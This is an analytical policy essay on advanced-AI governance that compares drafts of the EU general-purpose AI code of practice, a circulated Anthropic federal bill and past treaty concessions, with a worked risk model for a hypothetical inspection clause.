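### How the EU code changed between drafts

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to things such as public safety and fundamental rights. The code of practice explains how they can do this. Independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome chaired the drafting. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the group on technical safeguards. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part, and the chairs also held separate workshops for developers.

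These chairs had more freedom than a treaty chair because no company could block the text. But a code that no leading company signed would have been embarrassing, so the companies probably had some leverage.

| Commitment | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | First draft: for all models with systemic risk | Second draft: only in certain cases |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: developers must assess it | Third draft: no longer on the required list |
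| Performance indicators | Second draft: dozens of possible ones | Third draft: none |

The November 2024 first draft included a promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The AI Act did not require this, because it lets developers test models internally.

A month later the chairs published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which narrowed the commitment. A developer would not need outside assessors for a given risk if it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already sold in the EU and it had the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it looked in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own staff.

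The chairs explained that developers had objected to the measure because few qualified assessors existed and it might turn into a system of official approval, while other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. By the test for Article 7, the chairs traded part of the commitment, because a developer could now release some models without any outside assessment. The draft let the AI Office do assessments itself, which limited the exception for a shortage of assessors.

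Companies kept objecting, and Project DisCo, a blog run by the technology trade group CCIA, complained that EU legislators had explicitly rejected mandatory outside assessment when they negotiated the Act. This is a fair point about the chairs' authority, since their job was to explain how to comply with the law, and it is hard to justify using that job to add a duty legislators had rejected. The European think tank interface (2025) argued that the public needed stringent outside assessment to trust the companies' safety work.

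The final code of July 2025 kept the commitment to outside testing in roughly the form it took in the second draft. It exempted models that were as safe as an earlier one, and developers that searched early and found no qualified tester.

The code's drafters dropped discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The second draft listed five: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight. Signatories only had to consider privacy when looking for further risks. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the third draft left discrimination and privacy off the required list, although the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights. The final code requires signatories to assess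 the other four risks from the second draft's list.

It is harder to tell whether dropping discrimination from the code was a concession to companies. The chairs had said they were looking for risks specific to the most capable models, and a fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants, so they would have had a reason to drop it even if no company had complained. Either way, people who had counted on the code to address discrimination lost that protection.

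The performance indicators were measurable targets, such as giving outside researchers access to a released model within a suggested 30 days of a request, or having written procedures for 100 percent of the code's commitments. In March 2025 the chairs published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which dropped all the indicators and, by their account, sharpened the reporting duties instead. Dropping the target for written procedures lost little, because a developer could meet it with useless procedures. The 30-day target was more valuable, since without it the AI Office would find it harder to show that a developer was stalling.

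None of these changes altered the AI Act. Both drafts stated that following the code was not conclusive proof of compliance, and that developers still had to deal with systemic risks the code did not cover. The code's wording still matters in practice, because the Commission and EU governments later confirmed that signatories could use the code to show they comply.

### Who signed, and what they got

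The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The list did not include Meta or leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act.

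xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The chairs had written the code as three separate chapters, so xAI could reject the copyright and transparency chapters without rejecting the rest. For someone mainly worried about catastrophic risks, that was a good result, because the chapter xAI accepted is the one that deals with them. Authors and publishers who wanted the copyright rules would see it differently. xAI still has to obey the law on copyright and transparency, but must show in some other way that it does.

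Companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the AI Act does require the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. The maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories also have a joint taskforce with the AI Office, which gives them some influence over how officials apply the code.

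The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. These powers apply to both OpenAI and Meta, but OpenAI, as a signatory, can point to the code, while Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade officials that its own methods are adequate. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether signatories get gentler treatment.

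The concessions may have helped to win signatures, but the evidence is mixed. Meta refused to sign even after all the concessions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a text that still included outside testing, the commitment developers had opposed most strongly, which suggests that the chairs could hold firm on at least part of the text. The three companies might also have signed the first draft, since they would have gained little by refusing.

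The chairs had another advantage over a treaty chair in her last week of talks. The code has no signing deadline, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the EU could publish it without Meta and let the company sign later.

### Pledges in Seoul and New Delhi

Voluntary pledges can attract companies that a binding rule would not. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

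On paper this was stricter than Article 7, which only requires inspections, but each company set its own limit and could choose one its models were unlikely to reach.

The evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies by the end of 2025. Some signatories missed the deadline, and no outside body was responsible for judging whether the policies were adequate or whether the companies followed them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by not publishing details of its safety tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The wording was loose enough to support either position, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

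The companies' pledges at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 were milder. Leading American developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs, and to improve how they test models in different languages and settings. Both pledges are useful, especially in India, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The first probably changed little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already published studies of this kind.

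### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would have required frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire outside evaluators. It would also have preempted, or overridden, some state laws.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about passing any law that did not also limit regulation. Preempting state laws was a way to win these legislators' votes, but it put at risk a commitment to the states' power to protect their residents from dangerous AI.

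AI safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft weaker in two main ways. Evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet set standards, and the government would find it much harder to block a model.

Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk before it could block the model. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The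 court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the draft would leave people less protected than existing law. In his view, it seemed designed to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe, while giving the federal government a power it could rarely use. If he was right, then under the test for Article 7 the draft traded a principle, because a developer could keep running a model that a state court might otherwise have stopped.

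Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was less critical of the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought the weak blocking power might make sense to someone who feared that a president would use a stronger one against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this after its suspension in June. But Bullock warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the easiest and cheapest audits. He also considers preemption a serious drawback. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far, but said its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

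In return, the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and evaluators' access to information, and it covered models that escape containment. It also let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally. The EU code largely leaves out such models because it focuses on models for sale.

Critics also held Anthropic to its own published conditions. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) had written that Congress should not preempt state law without a rigorous federal regime that matched the framework's strongest measures. The framework had proposed standards for evaluators and suggested exploring licences, but the draft included neither. The contrast is weaker on blocking models, because the framework had only listed options, one of which was to make the government go to court.

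Cimino replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised proposals on evaluators, including ways to stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. By 22 October Anthropic had not released a revised text, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

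The concessions had angered safety advocates, and they did not satisfy David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser and one of the best-known opponents of regulation. He attacked the draft, saying it would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

Mowshowitz objected mainly to the timing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that Anthropic was offering a compromise suited to June, although public opinion had since moved towards regulation and Congress was about to change hands. The November election results supported his argument. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a plan to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws, according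 to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Preemption may still be useful in a deal. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will be four short, and President Trump can veto what they pass. His administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". But far fewer votes now depend on preemption than when Anthropic wrote its draft.

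### Whether a regulator needs companies to agree

A good practical argument for keeping companies in the coalition is that developers know far more about their models than officials do, and the models change every few months. A company that helped write a test is more likely to explain what the test missed than a hostile company, which can comply with the letter of the rule without volunteering any information.

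Companies can also stop a rule before it becomes law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state AI bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had passed. This looks like a domestic case of Underdal's law, and the bills that passed probably have little depth.

But companies do not always win these fights. In 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says she thinks companies will not deal with the coming risks unless governments change their incentives.

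Companies' consent matters much less once a law exists. The EU didn't need Meta's signature to make the AI Act apply to Meta, and the US government suspended Anthropic's models without needing the company's agreement. Officials can also compel companies to hand over information, although they may not know what to ask for. The suspension shows that a government with power over a developer can act quickly, but it was improvised and made American allies worry about losing access, so it is not a model for others.

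The chair of the Article 7 talks could use this too. If the AI power stays out, the forty could ban the sale of any frontier model in their countries until outside inspectors had tested it. The AI power's companies would then have to choose between accepting inspections and losing forty markets, even though their own government had refused to sign.

Whether they gave in would depend on how much those markets were worth and how long the forty countries could do without the models. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the models would soon press their governments to relent. The rule would also not cover models that a company kept for its own use or supplied only to its own country's army. The forty countries would still need the AI power's cooperation to regulate those.

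## Whether members won by concessions stay, and whether terms tighten

Anyone who asks the forty governments to soften Article 7 will probably promise that the AI power will join and stay, and that the weakened article will become stronger once everyone has joined. Negotiators have made both promises before, in some cases long enough ago that we can check whether they came true.

### A seabed deal written for the United States

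The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers shipping, fishing and coastal waters. Its Part XI also created an International Seabed Authority to control mining of the deep seabed beyond any country's waters. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign because of Part XI. He listed six objectives, and his administration promised to support ratification if negotiators met them. It also expected the Senate to approve, according to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman 1994). Most other industrial countries signed but held back from ratifying.

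In July 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks to win over the industrial countries. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* recounts how delegates first picked out nine problem areas, from voting to technology. In August 1993 several delegates, from both developed and developing countries, circulated a draft called the "boat paper", which did not necessarily reflect any government's position. That November the convention reached 60 ratifications, nearly all from developing countries, so it would take effect a year later whether or not the industrial countries had joined. After fifteen rounds of talks, the General Assembly adopted an agreement rewriting Part XI on 28 July 1994, by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

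| American objection | Change made in 1994 |
|---|---|
| An assembly with one vote per country would set policy | The assembly must work with a smaller council |
| The United States had no guaranteed council seat | The largest economy gets a seat |
| The council could act against American interests | Three states in a group of four can block most decisions |
| The treaty limited seabed production | No limits |
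| Companies had to share their mining technology | Governments only have a general duty to cooperate |
| Governments had to help fund the Authority's own mining company | No duty to fund it |
| Amendments could bind the United States without its consent | They cannot |

This traded a principle by the test for Article 7, because companies could now keep their technology to themselves. Developing countries had seen Part XI as a step towards a new world economic order. They were giving up less than they would have in 1982, though, because commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century and many governments had since moved towards free markets.

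The United States signed the day after the vote, and President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate that October. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026) records that the Senate's foreign relations committee recommended approval in the 2003–2004 Congress and again in December 2007. The full Senate has never voted. According to UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*, the United States took part in the Authority provisionally until 1998. It is now an observer with no vote and can't use the council seat that negotiators created for it.

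The concession worked on almost every other state. Germany joined in 1994, Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997, and by January 2026 the convention had 170 member states plus the EU. So the developing countries were probably right to accept the deal, even though it failed to bring in the state it was mainly meant for. Smaller concessions might have been enough to win over Germany and Japan, but nobody tried offering them.

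The United States lost little by staying out of the convention. Its governments have long treated much of the convention as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, and opponents of ratification argue that the country already enjoys most of the benefits. The 1994 agreement made membership more attractive without adding any disadvantage to staying out.

The American government is now using that freedom. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Seabed Authority replied that it alone had the legal mandate to regulate such mining. In January 2026 the administration merged the two stages of the permit process into one (S&P Global, *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters*, 2026). A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, expects a decision on its application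 by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The 1994 agreement had given special rights to American companies that had invested under the same 1980 law.

A narrower treaty did much better in the Senate. The 1995 agreement on fish stocks builds on the Law of the Sea convention, but a state can join it without joining the convention. The United States signed it that year and ratified it in August 1996. This somewhat supports moving a disputed clause into a separate treaty, although the fish agreement contained nothing that the Senate disliked as much as Part XI.

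### One word in Paris

Negotiators kept legal duties in the 2015 Paris climate agreement to a minimum so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. But on the last day, the final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. That would have created a new legal duty and probably required a Senate vote. The Americans objected, and the conference secretariat read out a change to "should" as one of several technical corrections. The change applied to every developed country.

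President Obama joined on 3 September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. The United States has since left twice:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Trump announces withdrawal |
| 4 November 2020 | First withdrawal takes effect |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States rejoins under President Biden |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal |
| 27 January 2026 | Second withdrawal takes effect |

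The first exit took more than three years because the agreement barred members from giving notice in its first three years and then required them to wait another year. The United States was therefore a member for nearly nine of the agreement's first ten years. For more than half of that time, it had a president who had rejected the agreement.

If a concession lets a president join an agreement without a Senate vote, the next president may be able to leave without one too. Requiring a Senate vote on the Paris Agreement would have made it harder for the United States to join, but would not necessarily have made its membership permanent. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the agreement's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

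The agreement survived both exits. No other country had left by the time the second took effect, so the softer terms may have helped keep the rest together. But many of those countries would presumably have accepted "shall", since it was in the draft until the United States objected.

### An exemption without membership

The global minimum tax shows how a holdout can win a concession without joining. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they operate. If one country taxed a company's profits at less than that, the company's home country could collect the difference. If the home country didn't, other countries where the company operated could. This last rule greatly reduced the benefit of staying out, much as the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol did.

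The Biden administration helped negotiate the deal, but Congress never adopted the rules. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States and told officials to prepare possible retaliation. Republicans in Congress then drafted a tax increase for investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the G7 governments agreed in principle to exempt American-based groups, and Congress dropped the tax increase at the Treasury secretary's request. On 5 January 2026 the wider group of about 147 countries accepted the exemption, starting with that financial year.

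Suppose an American company and a German one each earn €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 percent. Under the original rules, other governments could have collected roughly €10 million more from each. Now they can collect it only from the German company. The low-tax country may still charge both companies the difference itself, and the United States has its own tax on foreign profits, which its negotiators argued was comparable. But if those taxes fall short, other governments can no longer collect the rest from the American company.

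The United States adopted none of the common rules in return. The other countries avoided retaliation and kept the right to tax American companies' local profits at 15 percent. Those benefits may have been worth having, but they did not include American membership. Other countries can seek the same exemption if their own taxes are strict enough, and the group plans to review the arrangement by 2029. It is too early to tell how much tax revenue the exemption will cost or how many governments will ask for it.

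The members had found a way to penalize staying out, and it worked until the holdout threatened them with greater harm. If the forty tried to bar untested American models from their markets, they could expect a similar threat.

### The landmine ban refused the trade

In September 1997, governments met in Oslo to finish a treaty banning antipersonnel mines. The Clinton administration wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines helped defend South Korea, and another for mines packaged with anti-tank weapons. It also asked for a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. The conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so the United States had no veto. Supporters refused to make these exceptions. The United States did not sign, but 122 countries did that December, and the treaty took effect in March 1999.

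Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty peaked at 166 in 2025. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined, but the ban has probably influenced some states outside it. About 50 countries had produced antipersonnel mines before the treaty, and only about a dozen still did in the years before 2025. Legal trade in them nearly stopped. The United States barely used them after 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to Korea. But some of this restraint started before the treaty, as the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992. US policy has also changed since 2014. Trump loosened the limits in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in November 2024.

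Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. A treaty with the exception for Korea that the United States wanted might have achieved nearly as much, and American membership might have discouraged Biden from sending mines to Ukraine. But other countries with dangerous borders would have asked for the same exception.

Russia, which the treaty did not bind, later laid mines on a huge scale in its war against Ukraine. Five of the treaty's European members then decided that they needed mines too.

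| Country | Left the treaty |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

These departures reduced the membership to 161. Ukraine also announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no procedure for this and doesn't allow a state at war to leave until the fighting ends.

So refusing to trade did not guarantee a stable membership either. With a border exception, the five might have stayed, but as members allowed to lay mines along the Russian border. Under the strict text, it is at least obvious that they no longer accept the ban. It is more worrying for the chair that these members kept their promises for years and then left because of what a state outside the treaty was doing.

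### Starting weak on purpose

The promise that weak terms will grow stronger is based on a respectable method. Governments first agree on a framework treaty, which sets out broad aims, regular meetings and shared research but few firm duties. They then add protocols with specific duties, and each member can choose which protocols to join.

The standard example is the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which more than 30 governments in Europe and North America signed. Scandinavian countries wanted to stop acid rain caused by other countries' power stations, but Britain and West Germany opposed firm limits. The convention asked members only to try to limit pollution and, "as far as possible", to reduce it gradually, but later agreements were much more specific.

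| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Shared funding for a monitoring network |
| 1985 | Cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993 |
| 1988 | Hold nitrogen oxides at 1987 levels |
| 1994 | A separate sulphur target for each country, based on what its neighbours' soils and lakes could bear |
| 1999 | Limits on several pollutants together |
| 2012 | Stricter limits for 2020, with fine particles added |

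Monitoring helped because it showed how much of each country's pollution landed on its neighbours. West Germany changed sides in 1982, after scientists reported damage to its own forests. Reluctant governments also could not hold up the others. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out of the 1985 protocol, but the rest went ahead, and Britain later signed the 1994 protocol. In the autonomous weapons talks, by contrast, one objection can stop a protocol.

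Sulphur emissions in Europe have fallen by about 80 percent since 1990, partly for reasons other than the protocols. Power stations switched from coal to gas, heavy industry collapsed in the former communist countries, and the EU passed its own laws. The political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found in 2005 that members of the 1985 protocol had cut sulphur more than other countries but would probably have done so without it. The terms became stricter, but governments may have been agreeing to cuts they already intended to make.

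The UN climate talks used the same method with less success. They produced a framework convention in 1992, then binding targets at Kyoto, and then the Paris agreement, which lets each country set its own targets. Members must submit new pledges every five years, each stronger than the last. In 2015, the UN Environment Programme forecast 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century if countries kept all their pledges. By late 2025, that forecast had fallen to 2.3 to 2.5°C, and its forecast under existing policies was 2.8°C. Cheaper solar power and batteries explain part of the improvement, and it is hard to say how much the pledges added.

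Trade agreements offer a more systematic test. Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, examined 234 of them. Larger groups of countries tended to make shallower first agreements, but this pattern disappeared in follow-up agreements, which they attribute to what members had learned from the first. This is encouraging for a chair who wants to start with modest terms. However, countries are more likely to negotiate a second agreement if the first went well, so the follow-ups may come from groups that were easier to bring together anyway.

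### Stricter rules, weaker effects

An agreement can also become stricter on paper while doing less in practice. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) looks for this in world trade under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and, from 1995, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Both existed largely to increase trade, so the paper measures depth by how much more members traded with each other than they otherwise would have.

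They used 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. Their statistical model controlled for lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as distance and shared language, and for anything that affected all of one country's imports or exports in a given year, such as a recession. They tested whether the effect of membership changed as more countries joined.

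| | GATT | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | 10 (1948) | 98 (1995) |
| Extra trade between members at the start | About 20% | About 48% |
| Average extra trade over the whole period | About 7% | About 15% |
| Size at which the effect was no longer clear | About 60 members (1964) | About 148 members (2005) |

Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which let any member block new rules, so governments that had given up tariffs could protect their industries in other ways. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that veto, but members can still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the seven-seat appeals body had one judge left, too few to hear a case.

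The result depends partly on the method. Under a stricter method, the GATT did not clearly increase trade at any size, and the WTO did so only while it had fewer than about 125 members. Under a less strict one, the GATT's effect shrank but never disappeared. Membership also rose in most years, so an institution's growth is hard to separate from its age. The pattern held when the researchers later allowed for age, though it became weaker for the WTO.

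The study suggests that a wide membership can weaken an agreement even if nobody softens the text, because governments find ways around the rules and block enforcement. A chair who kept Article 7 intact but gave every member a veto over enforcement could have the same problem. The study is not direct evidence about softening a text to win members, because the GATT's written rules became stricter over time and later applicants often faced tougher entry terms than earlier ones.

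The creation of the WTO tightened terms among many members, after eight years of talks. The United States and the European Community ended those talks by preparing to leave the old GATT and join the new organisation. Any country that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Bearce and colleagues describe this as an exceptional use of power. The next round of talks began in 2001, and members effectively abandoned it in 2015.

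### What 224 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues' *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. They found 224, of which 82 had enough detail to combine statistically. One of the researchers told Nautilus that those 82 covered 53 treaties.

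Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The combined results for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will suffer little for breaking them.

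The researchers then compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance.

| Feature | Associated with larger effects? |
|---|---|
| Enforcement, such as fines or expulsion | Yes |
| Procedures for complaints | No |
| Oversight | No |
| Transparency | No |

This finding is a problem for supporters of Article 7, because inspection is a kind of oversight and the draft clause contains no penalty for a member that turns the inspectors away. But in many of these treaties, oversight means a committee reading governments' own reports, which is much weaker than letting outsiders test a model. The finding therefore doesn't show that inspections would fail, but it does suggest that the forty should be reluctant to trade away a penalty to keep the inspectors.

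Treaties from larger negotiating forums also tended to have smaller effects. Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern suggestive, and think drafters may weaken a text as they accommodate more governments. The effects were largest when researchers measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Negotiating and signing may therefore change how governments behave before any legal duty begins, which would make a holdout's signature worth more than its legal effect alone. But governments may also sign when they are already changing course, in which case the measured effect would include changes they would have made anyway.

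### Hard problems get weak treaties

None of these comparisons alone can show that weak terms cause poor results, because the difficulty of the problem may cause both. Negotiators weaken treaties where agreement is hard, and problems that are hard to agree on are often hard to solve. According to Bernauer and colleagues, the conventional view in their field is that harder problems lead to less ambitious cooperation.

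Suppose a strict treaty on an easy problem cuts pollution by 40 percent, while a weak treaty on a hard problem cuts it by 5 percent. If the governments facing the hard problem would have rejected a strict treaty and cut nothing, the weak terms gained 5 percentage points. Simply comparing the two treaties would wrongly suggest that weak terms made the cut 35 points smaller.

Comparing forums of different sizes has the same difficulty, because governments tend to take problems that affect everyone to the UN, while a few like-minded countries can settle easier ones among themselves. The trade study partly avoids this by following the same two institutions as they grow, but the trade barriers left for later rounds were probably the hardest to remove.

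Hoffman and colleagues' result on enforcement may be biased too, but in the other direction. Governments accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with penalties may succeed partly because their members planned to comply anyway. If so, adding fines to Article 7 would do less than the review implies, and might give the AI power another reason to stay out.

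## Where the trade fails for advanced AI

Softening Article 7 to bring in the AI power makes sense only if five premises hold:

1. The new member adds real coverage, meaning that its developers become safer than they were outside.
2. The clause that the chair gives up is not the one that does the work.
3. The other members can see whether everyone complies.
4. Governments have time to tighten the terms later.
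5. The governments that sign can bind the companies that build the systems.

The members of the Kyoto Protocol could correct some mistakes by negotiating again, because warming builds up slowly, but a mistake about advanced AI might be permanent.

### What a fifth developer adds

In an invented example, five developers train frontier models, and each could cause a catastrophe independently of the others. Each developer's yearly risk of causing one is 1 percent under a strong rule, 5 percent under a weak rule and 10 percent under no rule. Four of the developers are in member states and the fifth is in the holdout.

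The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that all five avoid one. If four follow the strong rule and the fifth stays outside, it is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 = 13.5 percent

If the chair weakens the rule and all five join, it is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6 percent

The concession halves the fifth developer's risk, from 10% to 5%, so the first premise holds. But it also raises the risk at each of the other four developers by 4 percentage points, which makes the world more dangerous overall.

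| Arrangement | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| No rule | 41.0% |
| Weak rule for all, but the fifth developer ignores it | 26.7% |
| Strong rule for four, fifth outside and racing | 23.2% |
| Weak rule for all five | 22.6% |
| Strong rule for four, fifth outside | 13.5% |
| Strong rule for four, weak rule for the fifth | 8.7% |
| Strong rule for all five | 4.9% |

The answer depends partly on what the outsider does next. If it speeds up while its rivals hold back, and its risk rises above about 19 percent, the strong coalition does worse than the weak treaty. An outsider might well hurry to win its rivals' customers, but it might also relax because nobody is close behind it, and the chair would have to guess which.

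The number of developers a holdout country keeps outside the treaty also matters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so an American refusal could leave three of the five outside. The strong rule would then give 28.6 percent, and the weak treaty would be better. This is the best reply on the first premise, but it applies to very few countries.

The calculation also assumes that the developers fail independently. If they all copy the same flawed method, they may fail in the same years. In the extreme case, the safer developers would fail only in years when the riskiest one did, so the total risk would equal the riskiest developer's. That would be 10 percent with the fifth developer outside and 5 percent with everyone under the weak rule, so the trade would reduce the total risk.

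An exception for the fifth developer alone cuts the total from 13.5 to 8.7 percent, but this gain is more easily lost than in the earlier example of strictness and coverage. If one other developer gets the same exception, the total is 12.4 percent. If two others do, it is 16 percent, and the members would have done better to leave the fifth developer out. Bringing the fifth developer under the strong rule would cut the total to 4.9 percent, so the members should be willing to offer a lot of chips, money or market access to achieve that.

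### The clause that does the work

The weak rule fails in this example because it lets each developer's risk rise from 1 to 5 percent. If it let that risk rise only to 2 percent, the total risk with all five developers in the coalition would be 9.6 percent, and the chair should accept the weak rule. The two options carry equal total risk when the weak rule lets each developer's risk rise to about 2.9 percent.

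So she needs to know how much danger the disputed clause prevents, which nobody can measure well. One clause may also depend on another that looks optional, as in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

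The draft would require developers to get approval for training a model with more than 10²² arithmetic operations and would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴, which is less than DeepSeek used for R1. It would also restrict research into better training methods, which many scientists would hate. To win over a reluctant government, negotiators could drop the research limits and keep the limits on computing.

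Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, the computing power needed for a model at the upper limit would fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A developer could then train an equally capable model without asking anyone, and the treaty's computing limits would no longer prevent much. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the highest estimate, the hundredfold reduction would take a little over a year.

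The best reply is that treaties also contain clauses that members can give up without defeating the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues made such a trade. Destroying the world's AI chips would give governments perhaps a decade's warning of a breakout, but their draft lets countries keep the chips and run existing models, because they thought a harsher treaty would be harder to adopt. That concession seems reasonable, as long as inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

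### Whether members can see a breach

The AI power wants to weaken inspections, so the chair might hope that technology could replace them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six mostly independent ways to check on large AI projects:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
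- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They think a full version of each could verify compliance on its own. The three that rely on people need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they work. Cheaters could probably evade the other three until researchers make substantial progress.

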